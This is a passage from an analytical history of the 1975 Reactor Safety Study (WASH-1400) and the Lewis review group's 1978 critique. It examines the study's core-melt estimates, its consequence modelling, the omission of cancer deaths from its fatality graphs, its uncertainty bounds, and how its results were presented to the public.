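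Lewis and colleagues could not say whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They thought the study team had raised it by giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident, and lowered it by dealing inadequately with common cause failures. They defended event trees and fault trees as a way of organizing logic, but noted that the trees suit some events badly, since a valve can leak instead of being open or shut, and a fire can vary in size and duration. Frank von Hippel, one of the group's seven members, dissented in a footnote. He doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to be highly confident that the core-melt rate was far below the limit set by experience.

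The team first assumed, without calculating it, that fires added little to the risk. In March 1975, before the report came out, a fire burned through electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The team worked out how close that fire had come to damaging the core and estimated that fires could cause a core melt about once in 100,000 reactor-years, or 20 per cent of the rate from all other causes. It decided that this fell within its existing uncertainty, but admitted that one fire was a limited basis for the conclusion. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little as the team believed. The team left out sabotage because nobody had a method for estimating its probability.

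The trees helped identify specific weaknesses in plants, even where the totals were doubtful. At Surry, two valves in a row separated the high-pressure cooling circuit from a low-pressure emergency system. One could fail open without anyone noticing, and if the second then broke, the accident would drain the reactor and open a path around the containment. The team estimated the frequency of this accident at four in a million per reactor-year, about half that of the plant's second most severe category of release, and calculated that a monthly test would reduce it by a factor of about 20. By 1978 the plants concerned had dealt with the problem.

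### From a melted core to deaths

A core melt kills people outside the plant only if radioactivity escapes. The team grouped the core-melt paths by how much would escape, with seven categories for Surry's type and four for Peach Bottom's. In about two-thirds of core melts at Surry, the molten fuel would melt through the concrete floor and the soil would trap most of the radioactivity. Only about one part in 100,000 of the core's caesium would then reach the air, compared with half of it in the category that includes the valve accident. Peach Bottom's containment is much smaller, and gases from the melting core would probably burst it, so its core melts would usually release more radioactivity. They were also less likely, and the two effects nearly cancelled. The early-death curves for the two types differed by less than the uncertainty in the calculation, so the team averaged them.

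To model how the cloud would travel, the team drew samples of 90 starting times from a year of hourly weather records at six typical sites, a quarter from each season. For each starting time, a computer program calculated how 54 radioactive substances would spread through the air and settle on the ground, using a standard model in which the cloud widens as it travels downwind in a straight line.

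To represent the population, the team divided the land around each site into 16 wedge-shaped sectors. It combined the sectors of all the reactors that shared a weather record, but kept the three most crowded ones separate so that averaging would not hide them. Each record covered about 17 reactors, so the wind would carry the cloud over each of those three sectors in about one accident in 270.

The team then multiplied the probabilities of the release, the weather and the population. This assumes that the three are independent, which seems reasonable. The team pointed out that a storm violent enough to damage a reactor would also disperse the cloud quickly. It calculated the health effects for 140,000 combinations.

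Before counting deaths, the program assumed that people within about 25 miles downwind would evacuate, at rates based on real American evacuations from floods, chemical spills and other non-nuclear emergencies. For the largest releases, the team allowed one to two hours of warning, so in a 10-mile-an-hour wind, people five miles away would have at least an hour and a half to leave. The 25-mile distance was optimistic, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's stricter emergency rules of 1980 required detailed evacuation plans only out to about ten miles. People might also behave differently in a nuclear accident, when they cannot see or smell the danger.

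The results for early deaths are below. The last column divides each frequency by the core-melt rate.

| Early deaths | Chance per reactor-year | For 100 plants | Share of core melts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 years | 1 in 150 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 500 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 |
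| 3,300 (the largest) | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million years | 1 in 50,000 |

The team's own figure for the first row was 1 in 170, because it rounded differently.

By these numbers, 149 core melts out of 150 would kill fewer than ten people within the year. In the team's release table, about a third of core melts put a tenth or more of the core's iodine into the air, so containment reduces the danger by a factor of about three, averaged over both types of plant. The remaining factor of about 50 comes from the weather, the wind direction, the small number of people near most plants, and evacuation. The core-melt rate sets the height of the nuclear curve, so an error in it would move the whole curve up or down by the same distance on the graph. Because the other factors set the curve's shape, an error in the evacuation model could change the slope as well, and no one could detect that error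 from the data on pumps and valves.

The largest accident is almost exactly as deadly as the worst case in the 1957 report that the study was meant to replace, although reactors had become much larger. Rasmussen's team mainly added a probability, and the Executive Summary's case for nuclear power depends far more on that probability than on the size of the worst case.

### Why the graphs show only early deaths

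The fatality graphs leave out delayed cancer deaths. According to a footnote in the Executive Summary, the other hazards kill people within a short time and the team had no data or predictions for their long-term effects, so comparisons of delayed deaths "cannot easily be made".

There was a fair reason to leave delayed deaths off the graph. Nobody had estimated how many people die of cancer years after breathing the smoke of a factory fire. In some disasters the delayed deaths may exceed the immediate ones, as they do in the highest estimates for the Banqiao flood. Counting delayed deaths only for reactors would have biased the graph against them.

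The problem with this rule is how many deaths it excludes. Chapter 5 of the main report has separate curves for deaths from cancer, which the team expected to appear from about 10 to 40 years after an accident. These curves show deaths *per year*, so readers have to multiply the figures by about 30 to compare them with the early deaths.

| Chance per reactor-year | Early deaths | Cancer deaths per year | Cancer deaths over 30 years |
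|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | fewer than 1 | 170 | about 5,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 110 | 460 | about 14,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 900 | 860 | about 26,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3,300 | 1,500 | 45,000 |

The figures in a row may describe different accidents, because early deaths are highest when a concentrated cloud passes over a crowded area near the plant, while cancers are highest when the radioactivity reaches millions of people. Cancer deaths still exceed early deaths in every row, by a factor of about 125 in the second and about 14 in the last.

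The first row matters most for the comparison. For 100 plants, an accident with about 5,000 eventual cancer deaths has a chance of one in 10,000 a year. It doesn't appear on the fatality graphs because they count only early deaths, starting at ten, and it causes almost none. If the graphs had counted all deaths, reactor accidents that kill 1,000 or more people would have been at least 100 times as frequent as the curve shows. The total for air crashes, fires, explosions and toxic gas would then be at most about 150 times the reactor figure, rather than the 15,000 times given by the summary's numbers. Toxic gas alone would be at most ten times as likely as reactors to kill 1,000 people, and meteors would be at least 100 times less likely than reactors to do so.

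Reactors are still safer than the other man-caused hazards on this count. The count leaves out delayed deaths from those hazards, and including them would widen the gap again by an unknown amount. Cancer deaths also arguably deserve less weight, since someone who dies of cancer 30 years after an accident loses fewer years of life than someone who dies within weeks. But if each cancer death counted for a third of an early one, the 14,000 in the second row would still be equivalent to about 4,600 early deaths, against 110 on the graph. The team had already calculated the numbers, so it could have plotted a second nuclear curve for all deaths, with a note that the other hazards had no equivalent.

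The team compared the cancers with the 17,000 cancer deaths a year that would normally occur among the 10 million or so people exposed. An extra 170 a year would be 1 per cent of that total, and even the 1,500 a year from the largest accident would be 9 per cent, which the team thought would probably be impossible to detect statistically. Even if that is true, it means only that nobody could identify the victims, who would number 45,000 by the team's own estimate.

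The graphs also leave out several other effects:

- **Thyroid illness.** The 1-in-a-million accident would cause about 1,400 thyroid nodules a year, which are small lumps that doctors can usually treat. The team took a third of them to be malignant and a tenth of those to be fatal. That is about 47 deaths a year, which the team included in its cancer estimates. Elsewhere in the main report it wrote that thyroid exposure would cause few deaths, if any.
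- **Genetic effects.** The same accident would cause about 25 cases a year in the first generation. The team suggested estimating the total by assuming that this rate would last for 150 years, which gives nearly 4,000 cases.
- **Land.** People would have to leave 130 square miles, and another 2,000 or so would need decontamination.

The estimate of affected land depends on how much radiation people are allowed to live with. The team set the limit for towns at 25 rem over 30 years (a rem is a unit of radiation dose weighted for biological harm). Doubling the limit would cut the affected area to a quarter and add about 10 per cent to the cancers. Lowering it to 10 rem would multiply the area by 2.5 and cut the cancers by about 10 per cent. The property-damage graph therefore depends on a trade-off between money and lives that a reader would not notice.

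### Criticism of the health estimates

The team published a draft in August 1974 and asked for comments. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975), which forms Appendix XI of the study, records about 90 responses totalling some 1,800 pages. The team separately summarized the reviews of six organizations, including the Environmental Protection Agency and a study group of the American Physical Society. Most of the comments that led to changes concerned the consequences of accidents, and in response the team rewrote almost all of the appendix that calculates them.

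One of the main objections from the Physical Society's group, which Harold Lewis had also chaired, was that the draft undercounted cancers from radioactivity that settles on the ground and stays there. The study team's own corrections also raised the estimates. It had used the wrong rate for the weathering of caesium, the process by which rain and soil gradually reduce people's exposure to it. Correcting this mistake, along with other changes, raised the average number of cancer deaths about sevenfold, the area needing decontamination fivefold and the area people would have to leave tenfold. A new method of calculating early illnesses organ by organ raised their number sixfold.

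The team wrote that all but one of its predictions had stayed within a factor of three of the draft, but then listed these four, which had not. It added that the changes did not affect its basic conclusion that reactor risks were relatively small. The fatality graphs leave out cancer deaths, so even a sevenfold error in this largest category of deaths would not have moved the line that most readers saw.

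The team had two main replies to the remaining criticism. It believed its new model was cautious, and that the figures for early effects, property damage and contaminated land were close to upper limits. For cancers, which it did not include in that list, it relied on a panel of health consultants. A 1972 report from the National Academy of Sciences had assumed that the risk falls in proportion to the dose, so that a tenth of the dose carries a tenth of the risk. The panel unanimously advised the team to treat that assumption as an upper limit, because most of the exposure after an accident would come in small doses received slowly. Following this advice roughly halved the estimate, and a more detailed calculation for each organ then roughly doubled it. The result was about 100 cancer deaths per million man-rem (for example, a million people receiving one rem each). Radiation-protection bodies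 now generally use a figure of about 500, which would raise the cancer estimates about fivefold if the doses were right.

The estimate of early deaths depends on the lethal dose. In the team's model, a whole-body dose of 320 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) kills one person in 10,000, 510 rad kills half, and 750 rad kills almost everyone. The 510 rad figure assumes hospital care with isolation, antibiotics and transfusions. Without such care, 300 to 400 rad kills about half of those exposed, yet the team's curve has almost no deaths at the lower end of that range. Such care was realistic for a few dozen patients, but it is much harder to believe for the largest accident, in which the team expected 45,000 people to need medical attention as well as the 3,300 who would die. Those two numbers come from separate curves, and most of the illnesses would be lung damage. But if treatment failed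 for only 7 per cent of the sick, the number of early deaths would roughly double.

Lewis and colleagues credited the team with being the first to calculate all these consequences systematically, and with showing that early deaths are only part of the damage. They also wanted the biological model updated and the effect of its assumptions tested before the agency used it for regulation. They thought the cloud model needed considerable refinement before it could describe any single site, because the team had built it for reactor sites as a group. They called the handling of outside comments "defective in many ways". The team had decided that most of the 1,800 pages of comments needed no reply, including those that disagreed without offering facts or analysis. Lewis and colleagues had some sympathy with that decision, since they found that serious criticism of reactor safety tended to come mixed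 with a lot of criticism that wasn't serious.

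## Setting the uncertainty bounds

The notes under the Executive Summary's two fatality graphs give margins of error for the nuclear curve, ranging from one-fifth to five times the plotted probability of an accident and from one-quarter to four times the plotted number of deaths. For the non-nuclear hazards, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave a range of one-twentieth to five times the plotted probability of the largest recorded event. In 1978 Lewis and colleagues judged the nuclear margins too narrow.

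An error in probability moves a curve up or down, and an error in deaths moves it sideways. At 1,000 deaths, the team's estimate for 100 plants is one accident in a million years, so an uncertainty factor of 5 gives a range from one in 200,000 years to one in 5 million. If the team had also undercounted deaths fourfold, accidents plotted at 250 deaths would really kill 1,000. The curve is about four times higher at 250 deaths than at 1,000, so the frequency at 1,000 would rise about fourfold. If both errors reached their limits, that frequency would be 20 times the published one. Independent errors rarely both reach their limits, and a standard way of combining them gives a factor of about 8.

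The property-damage graph has the same margins on probability but factors of 1/5 and 2 on cost. The team evidently thought its damage estimates were more likely to be too high than too low.

### Luck and judgment

The factors of 1/20 and 5 are the Poisson margins for a single recorded event, so they account only for chance variation in the count. The nuclear factors look similar but reflect the team's confidence in a calculation. They combine scatter in failure data, engineers' opinions about events with little or no data, and models of processes that nobody had observed.

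These notes make the calculated curve for reactor accidents look better known than the curves based on historical records. The probability range for a hurricane as deadly as Galveston's spans a factor of 100, while the range for a reactor accident with 3,300 early deaths, which had never happened, spans a factor of 25. The nuclear uncertainty factors are also the same all along the curve, although the rarest accidents depend on the most unlikely combinations of release, weather and population.

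A calculation can be more reliable than a historical record. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that nobody needs data to believe that a symmetrical coin comes up heads half the time. But a reactor has perhaps billions of possible paths from a first failure to a final outcome, so analysts have to select a few and simplify the rest. The better those simplifications are, the narrower the uncertainty bounds can be.

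### The review group

Congressman Morris Udall, whose committee held hearings on the study in 1976, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1977 to have a panel write a new summary. The commission declined to revise the summary but agreed to an independent review. It asked the reviewers to clarify the study's achievements and limitations, assess outside comments and the study team's responses, examine the state of the method, and recommend whether and how regulators should use it.

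Lewis, the chairman, was a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The other members were:

- Robert Budnitz of the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory
- Herbert Kouts of Brookhaven National Laboratory, who had directed reactor-safety research for the AEC and then the NRC
- Walter Loewenstein of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity companies' research body
- William Rowe of the Environmental Protection Agency
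- Frank von Hippel of Princeton University, who had already criticized the study publicly
- Fredrik Zachariasen, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology

The group met 12 times between August 1977 and September 1978. Saul Levine, who had run the study day to day and by then headed the commission's research office, recruited Lewis, and they drew up the charter and the proposed list of members. In 1978 Budnitz accepted a job as Levine's deputy. Lewis kept him in the group and wrote to the commission's chairman that Budnitz was honourable and needed for balance. These ties to the study could have made the group too gentle, but they make it hard to dismiss its criticism as the work of opponents of nuclear power. Von Hippel was the only member to record a dissent by name.

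### Thin data and missing errors

The team sometimes derived a probability distribution from a few observations. Its estimates for pipe failures spanned several powers of ten. Some components' failure rates came from other industries, and the team was uncertain how those components would behave in the heat, steam and radiation of a reactor accident. It had no direct experience of a reactor's pressure vessel bursting.

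Lewis and colleagues accepted the use of opinion where data ran out. They compared it to horse racing, where the final odds are only the opinions of handicappers and bettors but match the results remarkably well over many races. The comparison is limited because bettors see the result of every race, while nobody had seen a large reactor melt. The group complained that the study team often failed to label which numbers were measurements, which were opinions and which came from models. Without those labels, a reader cannot tell where the margins are least reliable.

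The team also fitted nearly everything to a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which makes a value five times too high as likely as one five times too low. Some of the data did not look lognormal, and in some cases all the observations lay on one side of the fitted curve. The team didn't think this mattered much, because the poor fits would change an estimate by a factor of two or at most three.

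Some of the models were worse than the data. During the Browns Ferry fire, the last four of the eleven valves that controlled the reactor's pressure failed after five and a half hours. An earlier failure would have been more dangerous, so the team estimated its probability. It assumed that the valves fail at random at a constant rate, with an average life of five and a half hours, and got a 63 per cent chance of an earlier failure. In fact the valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank, which ran out because the operators were using the valves so often. Lewis and colleagues noted that by the same reasoning a car that goes 250 miles on one tank of petrol has a 15 per cent chance of going 500 miles on the next.

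Even with good inputs, the team had to work out how the error in each one affected the final answer. If three independent numbers, each uncertain by a factor of 3, are multiplied together, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 7, already more than the 5 in the notes. If the three share a mistaken assumption and err in the same direction, the factor is 27. Adding up the probabilities of many paths to a core melt averages out some of the error, but only if the errors are independent, and many paths involve the same pumps, power supplies and operators.

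The group found that the team had carried errors through its calculations only in part. The team had left out the uncertainty in some of the ways a containment building can fail, in the control-rod calculation described below and in the biological effects of radiation. The margin on deaths has the same problem. Across the range of expert opinion on the lethal dose, the number of early deaths varies by a factor of two either way. The team also assumed that evacuation would be ineffective a third of the time. If ineffective evacuation were the average case, which the group thought quite possible, early deaths would triple. Together, a doubling and a tripling would multiply early deaths by six, which is outside the stated factor of 4.

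The team also extended its results from two plants to 100. It allowed for local weather and population but didn't estimate the extra uncertainty from differences in design. Peach Bottom had an automatic system that tripped its recirculation pumps if the reactor failed to shut down, which cut the calculated chance of a core melt from that cause by a factor of ten. Many plants of its type had no such system in 1975, and some still had none in 1978. Surry belonged to a class of plants with good protection against the same kind of accident. The team had expected results from its two plants to overstate the risk somewhat, but for this accident they probably understated it.

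At least one of the study's mistakes made reactors look less safe. When the team sorted core melts by the size of the release, it added to each category 10 per cent of the probability of its neighbours. For the rarest categories this addition was larger than the original figure, so it raised the risk estimate. The group called the procedure "plain wrong" and said it would have caused an outcry if it had lowered the estimate.

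The best evidence the team offered for its method was a figure that compared predicted and observed failure rates in 50 cases, and each pair agreed within a factor of 4. The group replied that the successful predictions were for simple equipment such as meters and switches, whose failure rate depends on one part with a known rate. These predictions don't test whether the method works for a whole reactor.

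### Three control rods

The most disputed calculation concerned control rods, which absorb neutrons to stop the chain reaction. The team wanted to estimate the chance that three particular neighbouring rods in a boiling water reactor would all fail to go in during a rapid emergency insertion, called a scram. Experience suggested that a single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts, but nobody knew how often one cause would disable several rods together.

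Common cause failures like this one require some allowance for ignorance, and there is a sound way to make it. An analyst lists the possible models of the system, calculates the failure probability under each, and averages the results, giving each model a weight equal to the analyst's confidence in it. The group accepted this in principle. The team, however, used only two models:

1. For the lower bound, the rods fail independently. The chance that all three fail is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻¹².
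2. For the upper bound, in 1 per cent of the cases in which one rod fails, they all fail. The chance is 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁶.
3. The team multiplied the two bounds and took the square root: √(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹.

This "square-root bounding" gives the geometric mean, which is the median of a lognormal distribution if the two bounds are symmetric around it on a logarithmic scale. The ordinary average of the same bounds is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues rounded the average to 10⁻⁶ and wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind".

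A weighted average of the two models would equal 10⁻⁹ only if the upper one had a weight of one in a thousand. That weight is hard to justify, because the team had some experimental basis for the upper model, or claimed to, whereas the lower one assumes that no common cause exists, which is the point in doubt. Yet making the lower bound 100 times smaller would make the answer ten times smaller, although nothing about the reactor would have changed.

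Assuming a lognormal distribution doesn't resolve the problem with the figure. If the two bounds are the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, its average is about 7 × 10⁻⁶, seven times the upper bound. An average that far outside the range suggests that the range is too wide for the distribution to be very meaningful.

The effect on the final result was smaller than a factor of 500, because the three rods were only one part of the system. The NRC's staff later estimated the chance of a failed scram from operating experience. At the Kahl reactor in Germany, a test found all the new relays in the shutdown circuit stuck because their plastic coating had not cured properly. One such failure in 659 reactor-years is a rate of 0.0015 a year. With monthly tests, a fault would last two weeks on average before anyone found it, so the chance that a scram would fail when needed was about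 6 in 100,000, four to five times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate.

Lewis and colleagues preferred the staff's method, but it relies on a single event, and such events could be up to 20 times rarer than that count suggests. The study's lower figure falls within that range. For pressurized water reactors like Surry, Erdmann, Kelly and colleagues (1979) reworked the calculation with actual failure data in *Probabilistic Safety Analysis V*, a report for EPRI. They found that the study had overstated the chance of a failed scram by a factor of about 10, and concluded that the two types of reactor were about equally reliable in this respect. The study's errors therefore went in opposite directions for its two plants, so it is hard to judge whether the total is too high or too low.

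The group advised giving only bounds when the data are this poor. It recommended that analysts try several methods, see how far the answers differ, and carry that spread through to the final result. Erdmann and colleagues did a similar test for steam explosions, which can happen when molten fuel falls into water. They found that these explosions hardly affect the risk to the public unless the chance of one, once an accident has begun, exceeds a threshold somewhere between 10 and 25 per cent. Even large errors in the estimated chance matter little if it stays below that threshold, so analysts can concentrate on inputs that affect the risk more.

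### Causes outside the trees

An uncertainty factor of 5 on a calculated total covers only what the calculation includes. If the team left out a cause of core melts, widening the margin around the other causes would not account for it.

Common cause failures are the main worry because they remove the advantage of backup systems. If an accident requires three independent failures, one or two of them will happen far more often than all three, so engineers can count the partial failures and learn from them. A fire or an earthquake can cause all three at once without that warning. It can also start sequences that the team discarded as too improbable. The team considered common causes only within the sequences it had already selected for other reasons, and the review group was not convinced that this covered them all. The review group thought the best protection was to deal with the initiating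 events directly, and it listed eight kinds, including fires, earthquakes, floods, human error and large electrical failures.

Omissions can come from mistakes as well as ignorance, as the study's treatment of earthquakes shows. The team reasoned that an earthquake would have to disable at least two safety systems to melt the core, and calculated that this was very unlikely. But it forgot to count the possible pairs of systems. Ten systems, for example, make 45 pairs. It also used the square-root method to estimate joint failures, although an earthquake shakes the whole plant at once. In 1976, T. Hsieh and David Okrent of UCLA allowed for errors in design and construction and calculated that earthquakes might add significantly to the risk. Lewis and colleagues did not choose between the two results, but they wanted a much more sophisticated analysis than anyone had done.

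Human error was harder to assess. None of the group's members specialized in it, and the outside experts they consulted generally thought the team had done well with weak data. The group suspected that the team had given operators too little credit for improvising, but that it might also have overlooked sequences in which an operator's mistake makes things much worse. The group saw no easy way to decide which effect was larger.

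Failure statistics also miss design defects that have not yet caused a failure. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in a fairly low wind because it twisted in a way its designers had not considered. When a baggage door failed on a DC-10 airliner, it buckled a structure that the hydraulic lines ran along. The group found possible examples in reactors too, including at Surry itself, where the water supply to some emergency pumps had less pressure than the pumps' manufacturer specified. The group could not tell how much such defects added to the chance of a core melt.

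Inspectors are supposed to catch such defects, and the study's treatment of inspection led to an accusation of dishonesty. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of nuclear safety, pointed to two memos in which E. Gilbert, a member of the study team, had outlined ways to handle the subject. One was to collect only evidence that the inspections worked. Gilbert preferred to examine the defects that inspectors had found, though he expected this to show that they had found and fixed all the major ones. The team left out the section on inspection, and Gilbert later wrote that critics could have misused the facts in it. Lewis and colleagues strongly disapproved of the team even considering the one-sided option, but they rejected the accusation of dishonesty. Von Hippel dissociated himself from that part of their report.

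Sabotage is the clearest omission. The group accepted the team's reason for leaving it out and called the omission "deliberate, and proper". The study drew on other analyses to argue that thick walls, shielding and backup systems also make a plant harder to sabotage, and that the worst result would be no worse than the worst accident. Even if that is right, it limits how many people sabotage could kill, not how often it would happen, and the comparison depends on frequency. The omission doesn't bias the graphs in an obvious way, since the air-crash curve also leaves out deliberate attacks, but it means the curves describe only accidents. The group added that where conventional war is possible, damaged reactors could add substantially to the danger, and that plants there should perhaps have different designs and locations.

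The group could not agree on how much risk all the missing causes might add. It defined a significant omission as one that would at least double the total risk. Nobody had found a new sequence that large in the three years since the study. Some members concluded that unidentified sequences would add a small multiple at most. Others had "a nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. In a second footnote, von Hippel repeated his doubt about the core-melt rate and extended it to the sum of all known and unknown sequences.

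### The verdict and the industry's reply

Lewis and colleagues believed that the error bounds on the accident probabilities were "in general, greatly understated". They were certain of this for the core-melt probability, but could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. They wrote that the final factor of 5 "is too small", but that they could not produce a better number in the time available.

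The group also considered the team's method sound and an important advance, and wanted the NRC to use it more widely and sooner. It called the study "a conscientious and honest effort" and the most complete picture available of reactor accident probabilities. It trusted the method most for ranking accidents against one another, since an error that affects every sequence equally doesn't change their order. It had the least confidence in the absolute probabilities, which the graphs depend on.

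The industry's reply accepted the criticism of the bounds but disputed that it was uncertain whether the study's results were too high or too low. EPRI compared the group's findings with two of its own 1975 reviews and reported general agreement, except on that question and on failed scrams. In the foreword to Erdmann and colleagues' report, EPRI's project manager commented that Lewis "found little that had not already been said".

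According to EPRI, the study's results could be too optimistic by a factor of less than 4, but were most likely pessimistic, with a mean 12 times too high and error bars 13 times too small. If the factor of 13 applies to each bound, the study's margin of 5 becomes 65; if it applies to the width of the whole band, the margin becomes about 18. In either case, assuming a lognormal distribution, the lower mean shifts the band down so far that its upper end is between a third and a half of the study's central estimate. EPRI was conceding that the team had known much less than it claimed, while arguing that nearly all of the extra uncertainty was in the direction of lower risk.

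EPRI represented companies that owned reactors, and its contractor, Science Applications, used the kind of analysis whose accuracy was in dispute. That isn't a reason to reject the result, and the finding on scrams at plants like Surry rests on failure data. But claiming that the error can't exceed a factor of 4 requires confidence that no important cause is missing, and several members of the Lewis group weren't confident of that. Loewenstein, EPRI's director of safety and analysis, was a member of the group, which declined to say whether the Reactor Safety Study's estimates were too high or too low.

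### What a wider margin does to the average

The Reactor Safety Study gives medians, so the true rate is as likely to be above each estimate as below it. The expected number of accidents depends on the mean, which is higher. Suppose the core-melt rate is equally likely to be one in 4,000 or one in 100,000 per reactor-year, five times above or below the study's estimate of one in 20,000. The mean is then about one in 7,700.

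Lewis and colleagues treated the study's use of medians as a problem of clear writing rather than statistics, because anyone who knows the median and spread of a lognormal distribution can calculate its mean. But some readers had mistaken the medians for means, so they thought the study team was predicting fewer failures than it was.

If *f* is the uncertainty factor and the bounds are the 5th and 95th percentiles, which is how EPRI read them, the calculation is:

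σ = ln(*f*) / 1.645

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

The next table applies this to the core-melt rate, keeping the median at one in 20,000.

| Uncertainty factor | Mean divided by median | Mean rate per reactor-year | Upper bound per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 20 | 5.3 | 1 in 3,800 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 200 |

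The median suggests one core melt every 200 years among 100 plants. The expected rate is higher, at about one every 125 years with the team's own uncertainty factor and one every 75 years with a factor of 10. A wider uncertainty range raises the expected number of accidents even though the median stays the same.

The last row is extreme. Nearly nine-tenths of its mean comes from the 5 per cent of the distribution with rates above one in 200 per reactor-year. By 1978 the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt, which made rates above one in 100 unlikely. But at a rate of one in 200, there would still have been about a 22 per cent chance of no core melt in that time, so experience could not yet rule out an error of a factor of 100.

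The table also assumes that the study's median was right. EPRI thought it was much too high, and a wider band around a lower median can have a lower mean than the study's. The table shows what follows if the errors in each direction roughly balance, which is one way to read the group's refusal to say which were larger.

### Which comparisons survive

The most direct test is to raise the reactor frequency and see which other hazards are still more likely. The next table does this for accidents with 1,000 or more deaths, using the Executive Summary's frequencies. Each entry is how many times more likely the hazard is than a reactor accident, counting only early deaths from reactors.

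| Hazard | As published | Reactors 5 times worse | Reactors 20 times worse | Reactors 100 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 40,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 400 |
| Earthquake | 20,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Explosion | 8,300 | 1,700 | 420 | 83 |
| Fire | 5,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 50 |
| Toxic gas | 1,000 | 200 | 50 | 10 |
| Air crash | 500 | 100 | 25 | 5 |
| Meteorite | 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

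Hurricanes remain more likely than reactor accidents to kill 1,000 people under any plausible correction. The two storms on record that killed more than 1,000 people give a Poisson lower bound of about one such storm in 200 years. Even at that rate, and if reactor accidents this deadly were 100 times more likely than the study estimated, the hurricanes would be about 50 times more likely.

The margin is smaller for dams. The lower bound on the frequency of a dam failure as deadly as Johnstown is about one in 1,600 years. Even if reactor accidents were 100 times more frequent than estimated, such a dam failure would still be about six times more likely. The claim that dam failures are more likely than reactor accidents to kill 1,000 people therefore holds, but the factor could be anywhere from single digits to many thousands.

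The air-crash and toxic-gas comparisons are less certain than they appear, because both frequencies at 1,000 deaths come from models and the notes give no error margin for modelled estimates. If the estimate for crashes into crowds were ten times too high and the reactor estimate 100 times too low, reactors would be twice as likely as aircraft to kill 1,000 people. At 100 deaths, the air-crash frequency comes from counted accidents and is 50,000 times the published reactor frequency, which leaves a wide margin for error.

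The uncertainty bounds invalidate the comparison with meteorites. WASH-1400 gives reactor and meteorite disasters equal frequencies, so any error in the reactor figure would make one more likely than the other. Its uncertainty factor of 5 means reactors could be five times as likely as meteorites to kill 1,000 people, or one-fifth as likely. The figures show only that both kinds of disaster looked rare.

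The gap is smaller for property damage. If the reactor figure were too low by a factor of 100, the ratio for a $1 billion earthquake would fall from 200 to two.

Counting the delayed cancer deaths raises the reactor frequency at 1,000 deaths at least 100-fold, which matters as much as the widest margin in the table. Applying the team's own factor of 5 as well would make toxic gas releases at most twice as likely as reactor accidents to kill 1,000 people, air crashes no more likely, and hurricanes at most 80 times as likely.

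## Summarizing the comparison for the public and policy makers

The public and policy makers read the Executive Summary more than any other part of the study. It gave the margins of error only in notes under the graphs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) simplified the results further in the press release announcing the study.

### The 1974 draft and its reviewers

Officials relied on the study before Rasmussen's team had any results. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) left the worst reactor accidents, which it called Class 9, out of its environmental impact statements because it considered them too improbable. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted evidence for this. Wellock writes that the AEC held the agency off by adding a passage to the statements that referred the question to the coming Reactor Safety Study. Rasmussen gave the commissioners a rough estimate that a core melt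 with serious health effects would happen about once in a million reactor-years. Wellock calls this more judgment than method, because Rasmussen had done little of the fault-tree work by then. A few months later, in September 1973, Rasmussen told a congressional committee that he expected the report to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power.

The August 1974 draft put the core-melt rate at about one in 17,000, far above the one in a million that people in the AEC had long assumed. But it found that most core melts would kill few people, and the trade magazine *Nuclear Industry* called the report "reassuring".

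Dixy Lee Ray, the AEC's chairman, gave Congress the first estimates that year. According to Bartel, she said that a major accident was about as likely as getting four of a kind twice at draw poker. The comparison is imprecise because the odds depend on whether players exchange cards. The chance of being dealt four of a kind is 1 in 4,165, so the chance of two such hands in a row is about 1 in 17 million. A good player who exchanges cards gets four of a kind about once in 420 hands, or twice in a row about once in 180,000 tries, which is nearly 100 times as likely. Critics objected that the team's estimates, unlike poker odds, were uncertain.

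The team asked government agencies, environmental groups, critics of nuclear power, lawyers and industry for comments, and it also received many that it had not asked for. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the team grouped similar comments from the 90 or so responses under 16 topics and answered each group together. Somewhat more comments led to an explanation than to a change in the report. Many received no reply, including some from readers who complained that the draft lacked something it already contained. The team blamed these oversights on the report's length.

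Reviewers repeatedly asked for two simple changes to the graphs: labeling the horizontal axis "early fatalities" instead of "fatalities", and showing correctly where each comparison curve changed from recorded events to extrapolation. The team made neither change, although Coppola and Hall later made the second using dashed lines. Lewis and colleagues called the failure to respond to the request about the label "egregious". They agreed that delayed deaths should not simply be added to early ones, but thought it equally wrong to leave them out.

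The group also quoted a reviewer whose company had counted 45 deficiencies in the draft and claimed that 34 of them remained in the final report. But the reviewer's own breakdown lists 14 adequate answers and four adequate revisions, which would leave at most 27 unresolved, still more than half.

Reviewers also had only 14 months between the draft and the final report, and many finished their work after it came out. Much of the country's expertise was in the reactor industry, and the group wrote that people there surely felt some inhibitions about criticizing the study.

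### What the summary left out

The final report appeared in October 1975. Several sentences in its Executive Summary look different beside the main report.

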